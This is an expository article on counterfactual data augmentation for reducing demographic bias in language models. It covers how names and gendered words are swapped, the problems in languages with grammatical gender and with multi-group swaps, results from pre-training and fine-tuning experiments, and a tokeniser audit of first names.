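Suppose the male names are John (100 men, 1 woman) and Casey (10 men, 4 women), and the female names are Mary (90 women, 2 men) and Robin (12 women, 5 men), where the counts are invented and in thousands. Pairing John with Mary and Casey with Robin gives a total distance of 12.3, while the other pairing gives 168.

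Both coordinates are necessary. Pairing names by frequency alone might match *John* with *Taylor*, which both men and women use. A male Taylor would then become John, with female pronouns. Pairing by gender alone might match the very common *James* with the rare *Sybil*. Sybil hardly ever appears in text about women, so after the swap the name would mostly occur in passages originally about men called James, and would become a new marker of male contexts. A separate program has to recognise when *Rose* or *Mark* is a name.

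The matching does not account for a name's origin. Tokpo and Calders give the example of a biography of a beauty queen from Zaporizhzhya, in Ukraine, whose name is spelled both Christina and Kristina. In the swapped version, the name becomes Joe in one sentence and Gilbert in the next, while the Miss Earth title stays the same. Replacing a Ukrainian name with *Gilbert* changes apparent nationality along with gender, so a model trained on the text learns from both changes at once. *EQUITRIAGE* avoids this by taking replacement names from lists that match on race as well as gender. It also includes versions that change only the gender words or only the name, which helps to separate their effects.

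### Languages with grammatical gender

In English, most words in a sentence stay the same when a person's gender changes. In Spanish, "el ingeniero alemán es muy experto" (the German engineer is very skilled) has to become "la ingeniera alemana es muy experta", which changes four words. Hebrew marks gender on verbs as well.

Zmigrod and colleagues handled this in four steps. Their program analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, works out which other words must follow, and writes those words in their new forms. The third step chooses the most probable set of grammatical tags, where a tag is a label such as "feminine singular". The probability of a set is proportional to

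∏ φ(*mᵢ*) · ψ(*mᵢ*, *mⱼ*),

where the product runs over pairs of grammatically linked words *i* and *j*, and *mᵢ* is the tag of word *i*. The factor ψ is high when two linked words agree as the language requires, and the program learns it from sentences with known grammar. The factor φ equals a number α greater than 1 if a word keeps its old tag, and 1 if it changes.

Suppose α is 3, and ψ is 5 for an article that agrees with its noun and 0.1 for one that doesn't. Once *ingeniero* has become *ingeniera*, keeping *el* scores 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 and changing it to *la* scores 1 × 5 = 5, so the article changes. For a word that doesn't need to agree, ψ is the same either way, so α makes keeping the word score higher than changing it.

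To test the program, native speakers rewrote 136 Spanish and 111 Hebrew sentences by hand. Excluding the noun that started the change, the program produced the right word form about 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. These figures make the program look better than it is, because most words didn't need to change. Of the tags that needed to change, the program found only about 74% in Spanish and 62% in Hebrew.

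It had particular trouble with phrases such as "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), where it couldn't tell that both nouns refer to one person. It also couldn't distinguish *alemán* the man from *alemán* the language. Still, swapping only the nouns is worse. A small language model of the time, trained on Spanish text changed in this way, rated the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" as more likely than the correct "El ingeniero bueno".

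More recent work uses a large language model for the entire swap. Nahurna and Romanyshyn (2025), in *Gender Swapping as a Data Augmentation Technique*, collected 1,513 Ukrainian sentences with job titles, 83% of them masculine and 4% feminine. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, to swap the genders. In the prompt, they listed the words to change and included three male and three female names chosen at random, so that the model would not keep using the names it tends to produce by default.

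Sixteen native speakers reviewed the results. They accepted 58.5% unchanged, corrected 37.6%, and rejected 3.9% as too complex or ambiguous. Some mistakes were errors in grammatical agreement, as in the Spanish and Hebrew work, but the model also changed names for no reason and produced feminine job titles that don't exist. The task is difficult partly because official rules for forming feminine job titles in Ukrainian date only from 2019 and such titles were rare in text before then, so a model has few examples to learn from.

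### Trained rewriters

For English, Qian and colleagues trained a model to do the rewriting. Over five months, 524 crowdworkers produced 98,583 rewritten passages, about 70% of them for gender and the rest split evenly between race and age. The resulting model takes a passage, a word in it that refers to a person, and a target group, then changes only what refers to that person.

One example sentence is "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek before sliding in next to her". The trained model changed the first woman to a man and left the friend female. One rule-based program wrote "him friends cheek", and another changed nothing. The trained model scored 86.7 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human rewrites on a scale of 0 to 100, while the two programs scored 80.6 and 72.3. The model had an advantage on this test because it had learned from rewrites made in the same project.

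Human rewriters also make mistakes, and a model can learn them. Someone marked *Scots* as a racial term, so a Scottish knight at the battle of Bannockburn became African American. When four experts audited 300 passages, they estimated that 5.7% contained a factual change that could offend a marginalised group.

Tokpo and Calders wanted to do without both crowdworkers and hand-made lists. Their system, FairFlow, starts from a single pair such as *she* and *he*:

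1. It trains a classifier on the embeddings of those two words in context, and collects other words that the classifier rates as clearly female or male.
2. A second network rearranges each embedding so that the gender information sits in a few of its numbers. The system replaces those numbers with the other group's average and looks up the word that results.
3. It swaps words using the new list, and two existing language models find and replace words that look out of place.
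4. A rewriter learns from the corrected pairs.

The automatic list includes *himself* and *herself*, which the older list lacked. It also pairs *human* with *female* and *Jesus* with *Mary*, and it treats *beautiful* and *handsome* as group markers, although these words are closer to the associations that CDA is meant to weaken. FairFlow's method of compiling the list leaves out any word that the embedding model's tokeniser splits into several tokens, so the list tends to miss rare markers, which were already at a disadvantage.

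On the biographies, a classifier judged that 98.5% of FairFlow's versions had changed gender, about the same as with the older list. FairFlow's text was also easier for GPT-2 to predict, with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text) of 39.9, compared with 43.5 for the older list. The original biographies scored 41.0, which suggests that FairFlow smooths the writing as well as swapping the markers. On public internet comments, FairFlow's success rate was 71%, lower than the older list's 79%.

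### Adding context with a large model

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026) go further and deliberately rewrite the text around the marker. In *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, they argue that bare swaps produce text unlike what a model saw in pre-training, and that this damages its command of language. Their method, Context-CDA, first swaps gender words using a list. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model from Meta, then rephrases each swapped sentence with more context.

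A filter removes sentences that the smaller model, the one in training, finds hard to interpret. For each sentence, the method samples several rephrasings and groups together those that imply each other. It then computes the semantic entropy,

SE = −(1/*K*) Σ log *p*(*Cⱼ*),

where *K* is the number of groups and *p*(*Cⱼ*) is the total probability of the rephrasings in group *j*. If all the rephrasings mean the same thing, the score is 0. With two equally likely meanings it is 0.69, and with five it is 1.61. The method drops the 30% of sentences with the highest scores, a threshold that worked better overall than 20% or 40%, though not on every measure.

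This filter checks whether a sentence is clear, but not whether the swap is correct. "He was pregnant when he started" is clear and might well pass. The paper reports no human rating of the rewrites. The added context also means that the copy differs from the original in more than the group marker. If Llama associates certain traits with male nurses, it can write them into the new context. Parihar and colleagues report better language scores after training than with plain CDA, but that doesn't show that the rewritten sentences are sound.

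Smaller instruction-following models can fail at much simpler edits. Tokpo and Calders asked a Llama model of the same size to swap Catholic and Muslim in a sentence about someone who left Orthodoxy for Roman Catholicism in 1579, and it wrote that the person converted "from Islam to Islam". ChatGPT did better, though it tended to leave the names of public figures unchanged, which can create a mismatch between name and pronoun but may also keep the text factually correct.

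### More than two groups

Most of these methods assume two groups, so each marker has one obvious counterpart. With five religions, each marker could be swapped for one from any of the other four, and many markers have no equivalent. Görge and colleagues ended up with 75 words for Islam and 18 for Buddhism, and dropped *hafiz*, a person who has memorised the Quran, partly because the other religions have no such word.

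The number of versions also grows quickly. A sentence about two people has four versions, counting the original, if each person can be either of two genders, and 25 if each can have any of five religions. So Qian and colleagues had their crowdworkers change one person and one attribute at a time.

Balancing the totals is also less straightforward. In the collection that Görge and colleagues used, Christianity has 16,725 mentions, Islam 5,416, Judaism 4,227, Hinduism 724 and Buddhism 377. Their careful method takes the largest group's excess over an equal share and divides it evenly among the others. Even if every planned swap were made, Islam would have about 8,200 mentions and Buddhism about 3,200. The imbalance score would fall from 0.41 to about 0.16, not to zero.

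A more basic problem is that English speakers use *he* and *she* whether or not gender matters, but usually mention religion or age only when it is relevant. "The engineer said she would review the code" works just as well with *he*. One sentence in the collection concerns a teacher whom a Catholic school reportedly fired after an obituary named her female partner. The plain method changed the school to a "muni school" and the careful one to a "hindu school", both of which make the story false. "Lutheran federal credit union" became a "jewish" one. The instructions for the careful method even give "The Jewish monk meditated daily" as an example of a natural replacement.

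Qian and colleagues note that many word lists leave out *black* and *white* because race words have other meanings. Age has no clear boundaries, and changing it affects the rest of the sentence. When Qian and colleagues' automatic rewriter changed an eleven-year-old narrator's age to twenty, it also changed "boys my age" to "men my age". A human rewriting the same text made the narrator eighteen and kept "boys my age".

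### How often the swaps are right

Görge and colleagues compare plain and careful swapping most directly on realistic text. The plain method picks a replacement at random from the other group's list, after checking the part of speech. The careful method first applies the filter for politics and history. A language model then chooses the replacement in 80% of cases, and the rest are chosen at random for variety. A language model also checks each result for grammar and factual accuracy. A human judge rated a random sample of 100 sentences.

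| Attribute | Method | Sentences changed | Imbalance score (DR) | Reduction | Decisions judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Plain | 190,000 | 0.216 → 0.121 | 44% | 40% |
| Gender | Careful | 80,000 | 0.216 → 0.080 | 63% | 77% |
| Age | Plain | 18,000 | 0.355 → 0.054 | 85% | 23% |
| Age | Careful | 1,300 | 0.355 → 0.334 | 6% | 78% |
| Religion | Plain | 6,100 | 0.409 → 0.217 | 47% | 6% |
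| Religion | Careful | 1,200 | 0.409 → 0.378 | 7% | 46% |

For gender, the careful method reduces the imbalance more than the plain method does, and more of its decisions are right. For age and religion it skips most swaps, so the text stays nearly as unbalanced as before. The plain method greatly reduces the imbalance in age, but fewer than a quarter of its decisions are right.

The last column counts a correct refusal as a correct decision. The careful method changed only about 2% of the sentences that mention age, so many of the correct decisions behind its 78% may be refusals, and the figure does not mean that 78% of the new sentences are good. The paper's general statement that careful swapping exceeds 70% correctness does not hold for religion. With only 100 sentences, sampling error could move a figure by up to about ten points either way. The gaps between the methods are much larger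 than that, but one person gave all the ratings, so we can't tell whether a second judge would agree.

The plain method's 44% reduction for gender also involved a reversal, from a majority of male terms to a majority of female ones. Changing about 178,000 of the male terms to female ones would have made the two totals equal, but the plain method altered 190,000 sentences, each with at least one male term. Its score of 0.121 is then possible only if it went well past balance and left female terms with about 62% of the total. The careful method changed fewer sentences and probably stopped short of balance, with male terms still at about 58%.

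Because the swaps only replace male words with female ones, they also change some sentences in unintended ways. One sentence listed as valid in the instructions for the final check describes a woman who wants a celebrity girlfriend, where the original may have said "boyfriend". The sentence is grammatical, but the swap has changed the woman's apparent sexual orientation, not her gender.

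## Training on the swapped text

Once the swapped text exists, a developer has to decide how to mix it with the originals and when in training to use it. A short derivation shows what the mix should achieve if everything goes well.

### Why swapping should work

Let *P*(*x*) be the share of the original text made up of the sentence *x*, and let *s* be a swap that undoes itself, so that *s*(*s*(*x*)) = *x*. If *s* turns "she is a nurse" into "he is a nurse", it also has to turn "he is a nurse" into "she is a nurse". Two-sided augmentation keeps every sentence and adds its swapped copy. A sentence can therefore enter the new text either as an original or as the copy of its counterpart. Since the text is now twice as long, the sentence's share becomes

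*P*′(*x*) = ½[*P*(*x*) + *P*(*s*(*x*))].

Replacing *x* with *s*(*x*) only swaps the two terms on the right, so *P*′(*s*(*x*)) = *P*′(*x*), which means every sentence is now exactly as common as its counterpart.

The same goes for the openings of sentences. Let *c* be an opening such as "she is a", and let *w* be a neutral word, meaning one that the swap leaves alone, such as *nurse*. The probability of *w* after *c* is the share of sentences that begin with *c* and then *w*, divided by the share that begin with *c*. Both shares are the same for "he is a", so

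*P*′(*w* | *c*) = *P*′(*w* | *s*(*c*)).

A model that fits the augmented text perfectly will assign *nurse* the same probability after either pronoun. That probability is the average of the two original ones, weighted by how often each opening occurred in the original text. Counterfactual data substitution in a random half of the texts gives the same formula on average.

### Where the argument breaks down

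The argument holds only if the swap list contains every marker. If a sentence's only marker is missing from the list, its copy is identical to the original, and the association is as strong as before. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, found this problem when they trained the language model BERT on text with swapped gender words but unswapped names. They put a person in the first slot of templates such as "___ studied ___ at college", had the model fill the second, and counted the words per template that it supplied significantly more often for one gender. When the first slot held a phrase such as "the poetess", the count was 1.0 for the public version of BERT and 0.1 for theirs. When it held a first name, the counts were 3.4 and 3.1.

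Many swaps also don't restore the original text when applied twice. Suppose a text mentions "his patients" ten times and "her patients" ten times, and a crude word list turns both *his* and *him* into *her*, but always turns *her* into *him*. After augmentation there are 20 mentions of "her patients", 10 of "his patients" and 10 of "him patients". Some published lists also contain plain mistakes. The list in *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) pairs both *baron* and *barons* with *baronesses*, so the singular *baron* becomes a plural and the reverse swap can't recover both words.

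Even a grammatically correct swap leaves one harmless difference. "She gave her" can continue with *a* or *brother*, but "he gave him" can hardly continue with *brother*. A model that predicts text from left to right will therefore rightly assign different probabilities to the next word after the two openings.

The model also has to train for long enough to match the new text. A model pre-trained from scratch on that text roughly does, because it trains on nothing else. A finished model given further training starts from its old probabilities and may move only part of the way to the new ones. For example, if it starts by associating 90% of nurses with "she" and the new text has 50%, moving a quarter of the way leaves it at 80%.

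Finally, the formula treats sentences as strings of words, whereas the model works on tokens. With unlimited data, a model could learn to treat a name split into several tokens the same as a single-token name, but in practice it may learn more slowly about the split name, even from perfectly balanced text.

### The arithmetic of the variants

Suppose a collection has 400 sentences about people at work. Of the 100 about nurses, 90 use "she" and 10 use "he". Of the 300 about engineers, 30 use "she" and 270 use "he". The table shows these counts for different training texts, with averages for the methods that choose sentences at random. The last column is the imbalance score, DR, which is 0 when both pronouns are equally common overall.

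| Training text | Nurse (she / he) | Engineer (she / he) | Nurses with "she" | Engineers with "she" | DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 / 10 | 30 / 270 | 90% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Two-sided augmentation | 100 / 100 | 300 / 300 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Substitution in a random half | 50 / 50 | 150 / 150 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Originals plus female copies of male sentences | 100 / 10 | 300 / 270 | 91% | 53% | 0.09 |
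| 80 random male sentences made female | 93 / 7 | 107 / 193 | 93% | 36% | 0 |
| Swapped text alone | 10 / 90 | 270 / 30 | 10% | 90% | 0.20 |
| Every "he" made "she" | 100 / 0 | 300 / 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |

Two-sided augmentation makes "she" and "he" exactly equally common for both jobs. Substitution does so only on average, since each sentence is equally likely to end up with either pronoun. Of the 100 nurse sentences, the number with "she" will typically be about five away from 50. If a job has only ten sentences, the split will be seven to three or worse about a third of the time. Swapping whole documents makes these deviations larger, so two-sided augmentation has an advantage for rare jobs.

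The one-directional methods again leave much of the association in place. Adding a female copy of each male sentence cuts the imbalance score from 0.20 to about 0.09 and changes *engineer* from 10% to 53% female, but *nurse* is still 91% female because there were few male nurses to copy. Replacing 80 male sentences with female versions removes the overall imbalance but makes *nurse* slightly more female, since some of the few male nurses become women.

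Training on the swapped text alone reverses the stereotype, so it makes no sense for a new model. It can be useful for a model that is already trained, because the model starts at 90% and passes 50% as it moves towards 10%. Swapped text can move the model further than two-sided text would in the same amount of training, but training has to stop near 50%. Webster and colleagues found that swapped sentences alone shifted their measures more than two-sided text did, but sometimes past zero.

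### Pre-training from scratch

Pre-training from scratch comes closest to the conditions assumed in the algebra, but it takes the most compute. Webster and colleagues trained BERT Large, with 334 million parameters, for a million steps on English Wikipedia with two-sided augmentation. This took 36 hours on specialised hardware, compared with 3.5 hours for 100,000 steps of further training on an existing model. They also trained ALBERT Large, a related model with 18 million parameters. They included sentences without gendered words twice, unchanged, so that augmentation would not increase the share of gendered sentences in the text.

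They then fine-tuned the models on three tasks: working out which person a pronoun refers to, rating how similar two sentences are (for example, "A woman is walking" and "A nurse is walking"), and naming a person's profession from a biography. For the pronoun and similarity tasks, the bias measure is the correlation between the model's tilt towards women for each profession and the actual share of women in it. For biographies, it is how steeply the accuracy gap between women and men rises with that share. All three measures should be near zero.

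| Measure | BERT, public | BERT, swapped text | ALBERT, public | ALBERT, swapped text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Biographies | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

Accuracy on the tasks fell by at most one percentage point. The pronoun and similarity scores improved in both models, although the 0.06 is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.21 over five rounds of fine-tuning. Scores on the biographies did not improve. The biographies are the only real web text among the three tests, while the other two fill templates with words like those on the swap list. Webster and colleagues warn that the biographies' labels are noisy, but the pattern fits the idea that swapping works best on sentences that resemble the swaps.

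Webster and colleagues compared the models trained on swapped text with the publicly released models, not with new models trained on unaltered text. This matters because a bias score can improve a great deal without any change to the text. In another experiment in the same study, they gave the public BERT 100,000 steps of further training on ordinary Wikipedia text with more dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The pronoun correlation fell from 0.37 to 0.10, further than with swapped text, and the count of gendered words for first names fell from 3.4 to 0.7. Accuracy on the pronoun task also dropped, from 93% to 88%.

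Qian and colleagues trained a model called FairBERTa on books and Wikipedia text that their automatic rewriter had altered. As a control, they trained a model of the same design, RoBERTa, on the unaltered text. They made this comparison with 3 gigabytes of text and again with 16. One of their measures, HolisticBias, is the share of pairs of group descriptions that the model treats significantly differently in otherwise identical sentences. They also used CrowS-Pairs, tests of association between embeddings, and an average over six language-understanding tasks.

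| Measure | RoBERTa, 3 GB | FairBERTa, 3 GB | RoBERTa, 16 GB | FairBERTa, 16 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HolisticBias, all groups (ideal 0) | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| HolisticBias, gender (ideal 0) | 0.34 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Significant association tests, out of 32 | 13 | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (ideal 50) | 53.8 | 54.6 | 54.6 | 51.1 |
| CrowS-Pairs, race (ideal 50) | 56.2 | 50.6 | 54.8 | 54.3 |
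| CrowS-Pairs, age (ideal 50) | 49.4 | 56.3 | 49.4 | 60.9 |
| Language understanding (ideal 100) | 79.9 | 79.1 | 83.0 | 83.6 |

Most of the gains were modest, and the CrowS-Pairs score for age got clearly worse. Qian and colleagues suspect the reason is that English expresses age in so many ways, including numbers. Language understanding hardly declined. These results are fairly good evidence that rewriting the pre-training text weakens associations but leaves most of them in place.

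One reason may be how the program rewrote the text. It cut the text into passages of 256 tokens and, in each passage with a marker, picked one marked word at random and changed that person to another group. If each passage mentioned just one person, the 90 female and 10 male nurses in the toy collection would become, on average, 5 women, 45 men and 50 non-binary people, which is far from balanced. Real passages often mention several people, and the program left the others unchanged, so the resulting mix could be too stereotyped in some places and reversed in others. The formula for two-sided augmentation doesn't describe this mix.

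The two teams, one at Google and one at Facebook, both announced that they would release their models. Google's are called Zari. Both teams built small research models that mainly analyse text, so their release is little evidence of how either company trains its chatbots.

### Changing the text partway through pre-training

Researchers can use less compute by starting from a saved copy of a model and repeating only part of its pre-training, this time on the swapped text. The original model is then an almost ideal control, because it was trained on the same documents in the same order, without the swaps.

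In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) used swapped text for the last part of training. They used four models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 300 billion tokens. In the last 21 billion tokens (7%), they changed every masculine pronoun to a feminine one. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, they also tried changing the last 63 billion (21%). As in the last row of the toy table, no "he" is left in the changed text.

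The researchers had the models choose between "him" and "her" as a replacement for a job title in a sentence, and recorded how often the choice fitted the stereotype. The share of stereotyped choices fell in every model, and to below half in the largest. Preference for stereotyped sentences on CrowS-Pairs also declined at every size, most clearly in the larger models, which had started out more biased. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage hardly changed.

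These results show that changing the text late in training can have a large effect, but they don't show that the models became even-handed. If half the job titles have a male stereotype, a model that always answers "her" gets a stereotype score of one half, which counts as no bias. Part of the improvement could come from a general tilt towards "her". That tilt can't explain why the largest model scored below one half, because a model can only do so by choosing "him" for some stereotypically female jobs. Biderman and colleagues presented the work as a test of how the data shapes the model. A developer who wanted a balanced model would need copies of the text swapped in both directions.

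Nadkarni and colleagues ran their OLMo 2 experiment near the start of pre-training, between steps 5,500 and 6,000 for the smaller model and between steps 2,000 and 2,150 for the larger. Flipping the pronouns altered 4.5% to 12.1% of the documents but only 0.4% to 0.7% of the tokens. It is encouraging that such small edits narrowed the gap, although the tests used only 18 to 91 pairs of sentences, chosen because the model had shown a bias on them. They did not continue to the end of pre-training. If they had, the models might have relearned the stereotype from the unaltered text that normally follows. Changes made at the very end, as in the Pythia experiment, avoid this problem unless someone later fine-tunes the model.

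### Continued training of a finished model

Most developers who want to use CDA start with a model that is already trained. Webster and colleagues tested CDA on one such model, the public BERT Large, with 100,000 further steps of two-sided training. This time they replaced only first names beginning with A to M. Each replacement name had the same gender as the original, the other gender, or a gender chosen at random. They then repeated the gap-filling test with the names they had replaced, with names from N to Z, and with gendered nouns. Lower counts mean fewer gendered answers.

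| Replacement name | Names A–M | Names N–Z | Gendered nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| Same gender | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Other gender | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Random gender | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.8 |

Webster and colleagues emphasise the last row, where the improvement spread to names and nouns that the training had not replaced. This suggests that the model had learned something about gender in general, not just about individual names. The second row is as important, because exchanging Mary for Anna lowered the count for names A–M from 3.9 to 2.5 even though it does nothing to break a link between women and nursing. This drop was slightly larger than the one from exchanging Mary for a man's name. Much of the apparent gain from gender swaps must have another cause, such as the further training or the shuffling of names.

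The order of the results also contradicts the formula. If 90 of 100 nurses have women's names, adding copies with the other gender makes the total 50% female, while adding copies with random gender makes it 70%. Swapping the gender should therefore work better, but randomising it did. Perhaps the training was too short or the pronouns around the names interfered. Either way, this experiment does not fit the simple picture of a model that adopts the proportions in its new text.

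Parihar and colleagues ran the most recent test of continued training, using their Context-CDA method, in which a larger model rewrites the swapped sentences with more context. They trained BERT, its smaller version DistilBERT, T5, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B (about a billion parameters) on altered news commentary. They report final scores for BERT and GPT-2 on the gender items of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. As before, the ideal is 50 for the stereotype score (SS) and the CrowS-Pairs score, and 100 for the language modelling score (LMS) and the combined score (ICAT).

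| Model | Training | SS | LMS | ICAT | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
| BERT | Plain CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | None | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2 | Plain CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Plain CDA lowered BERT's stereotype score by 1.4 points, but it also lowered the language score by 11.5, so the combined score fell below that of the untouched model. Context-CDA lowered BERT's stereotype score by 2.2 points and its language score by only 1.2. In GPT-2, it lowered the stereotype score by 7.0 points and the language score by 2.2. Parihar and colleagues found that Context-CDA had a similar advantage over plain CDA in the other three models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the stereotype score fell during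 the first 25 passes through the text and then levelled off.

The study has no control fine-tuning, which limits what can be concluded from these numbers. Parihar and colleagues say that scores settled only after 75 to 85 passes through the same news text. So much repetition of a narrow collection could damage a model's language ability whether or not the pronouns were swapped. The larger model's sentences might then help simply because they are more varied. Testing this would require training on unaltered news text, and on news text that the larger model had rephrased without any swaps.

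CDA also seems to slightly change which gendered words GPT-2 predicts. From a list of about 200 such words, Parihar and colleagues took the 20 that GPT-2 rated most likely to come next in each context. In the untouched model, the most common result was 7 male words and 13 female ones. After either kind of CDA, it was 8 and 12. When they fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 for practical tasks, Context-CDA did about as well as plain CDA on the gender gap in biographies and in a test of logical inference. It did better on sentence similarity, but only in BERT. The added context seems to do more to preserve language ability than to make decisions fairer.

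The comparison with other methods doesn't settle much either. The paper reports a language score of 77.5 for the original GPT-2, but scores between 87.4 and 91.0 for three versions debiased with other methods. Debiasing is unlikely to have improved the model's language ability that much, so those scores were probably computed differently. If they were comparable, all three methods would rank ahead of Context-CDA on the combined score.

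### Adapters and larger models

Continued training normally adjusts all of a model's parameters, which takes more computing power as models grow. Developers can instead freeze the original model and train only an adapter, a small set of additional parameters that they can store separately and remove later. One common form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), represents the change to each large table of parameters as the product of two much thinner tables. For a table with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, the full change has 16 million numbers, but with thin tables of width 8 the adapter needs only 64,000. In principle, restricting the changes an adapter can make protects the model's language ability.

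Parihar and colleagues' comparison includes a version of GPT-2 debiased by parameter-efficient training of this sort on Wikipedia text. It had the highest language score, 91.0, but its stereotype score of 60.4 was higher than after either kind of CDA. If the scores were comparable, this would suggest that a lighter intervention preserves more of the model's language ability but removes less of the bias.

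Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, tested larger models, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B. As a baseline for their own method, they trained the models on the anti-stereotyped sentences from one part of StereoSet and tested them on another part. They call this baseline CDA, but the label is misleading because they did not swap the markers in a collection of text. The baseline is closer to training on swapped text alone, with sentences in the same style as the test.

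The overall stereotype score fell from 65.2 to 47.6 in Mistral and from 67.7 to 55.2 in Llama. In Llama, the score for professions fell from 68.4 to 50.4, but the score for gender fell only from 75.3 to 69.1. The language score rose in both models, by 1.7 and 4.3 points, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the benchmark. Their interpretation is plausible, because the effect was much less consistent on CrowS-Pairs. There, Mistral's gender score fell only from 63.0 to 58.8 and its religion score rose from 69.5 to 71.4, while Llama's gender score fell past the neutral score of 50, from 60.3 to 40.1. These results are therefore a poor guide to how two-sided augmentation of ordinary text would affect models of this size.

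Liu and colleagues' own method trains the model with LoRA to make stereotyped sentences less likely and anti-stereotyped ones more likely, and exchanges the two sets if the bias starts to reverse. A further term in the loss keeps the model's predictions on unrelated text close to the original ones. The method lowered Llama's stereotype score to 51.7 and its language score by 0.4 points.

They then attached the adapter trained on each base model, without retraining it, to the version that the model's developer had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The stereotype score fell from 65.2 to 53.6 in Mistral and from 66.0 to 50.8 in Llama. If an adapter trained on properly swapped text behaved the same way, developers could train it once for a base model and reuse it in products built on that model. However, the test again used StereoSet, so although it shows that the learned preferences carry over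 to the fine-tuned versions, it doesn't show that they extend to other kinds of text.

### Training for a particular task

Swapping only the fine-tuning examples takes the fewest resources. Qian and colleagues compared this with changing the pre-training text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and FairBERTa on ordinary task data and on data that their rewriter had altered, keeping the correct answers the same. Then they altered the test questions and counted how many of each model's answers changed. The table gives averages over five tasks for the models pre-trained on 16 gigabytes of text, recalculated from the individual results because some of the paper's averages don't match them.

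| Pre-training text | Ordinary task data | Altered task data |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered (RoBERTa) | 5.7% | 3.3% |
| Altered (FairBERTa) | 4.7% | 3.3% |

Altering the task data reduced the changes more than altering the whole pre-training text did, and doing both brought no further gain. With 3 gigabytes of pre-training text, the same four averages were 5.0% and 4.2% for RoBERTa and 3.9% and 3.7% for FairBERTa, so altering the pre-training text reduced the changes more in that case. Average accuracy rose or fell by less than a point. The advantage of altering task data may partly reflect the test itself, since the same program rewrote both the training examples and the test questions. A model could learn to ignore the program's usual edits and still react to a marker that the program rarely changes.

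Changes made in pre-training may outlast later training, a benefit that this test misses. Webster and colleagues tracked their measure of sentence similarity while they fine-tuned BERT on ordinary task data. The link between gender and profession grew as the model learned the task, but it remained weaker in the model pre-trained on swapped text than in the public one. A developer who supplies a base model to many others can't control their task data, so even partial resistance is useful.

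Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, trained a classifier to recognise 28 professions from web biographies. They made counterfactual copies of the biographies by changing the gender in a model's internal representation of each one and translating the result back into text. With the original biographies alone, the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men was 14.3 percentage points. Adding the most strongly altered copies reduced the gap to 10.6 points, while accuracy fell from 86.4% to 85.8%.

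These copies change more than the markers. In one example, a Florida lawyer named Barry Wax becomes a woman who works in family law, although the original biography doesn't mention that field. Such changes can add new stereotypes to the training data, even if the overall gap shrinks. The copies are also only slightly better than a much simpler remedy. When Avitan and colleagues just removed pronouns and other indications of gender from the biographies, the gap fell to 11.2 points, with an accuracy of 85.3%.

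## Finding group markers that the tokeniser treats unequally

Swapping names in the training text does not change the tokeniser, which still keeps some names whole and splits others. Before equalising the tokenisation of names and other group markers, a developer needs to know which ones the tokeniser splits and whether the model treats those differently.

The audit begins with a list of markers that could replace each other in a sentence, such as first names, skin-toned versions of the same emoji, or pronouns (including neopronouns such as *xe*, which some tokenisers split). The auditor then counts the tokens in each marker. Capitalisation and spacing can change the count, because many tokenisers treat *Mary*, *mary* and *Mary* with a space in front as three different strings.

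The auditor also has to account for frequency and length, because BPE keeps frequent strings whole and long strings need more merges. Here is an invented example with 100 names in each group.

| Group | Common names kept whole | Rare names kept whole | All names kept whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 of 70 (80%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 59 of 100 |
| B | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 80 (10%) | 24 of 100 |

The 35-point gap arises only because group B has more rare names, though it still matters to the people who have those names. The tokeniser splits mostly rare names, so the last step of the audit, which looks for a difference inside the model, needs pairs of names that are about equally common.

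### First names in twelve tokenisers

In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, published in September 2026, Nayeem and Rafiei applied all these steps to first names. They collected 497,583 single-word names from Florida's voter register and from states' baby-name records. The register lists each voter's race and gender, so they could identify the group that most bearers of a name belong to. A "Black female-associated" name is one whose bearers are mostly Black women, though any individual bearer may be of another race or gender.

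They checked the names against 12 tokenisers, including those of GPT-5, Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Some of these are the same, leaving eight distinct patterns. Only 23,095 names (4.6%) are a single token in at least one tokeniser, and 4,052 (0.8%) are a single token in all of them. DeepSeek's vocabulary has the fewest single-token names (4,998), and Cohere's Aya Expanse has the most (20,020).

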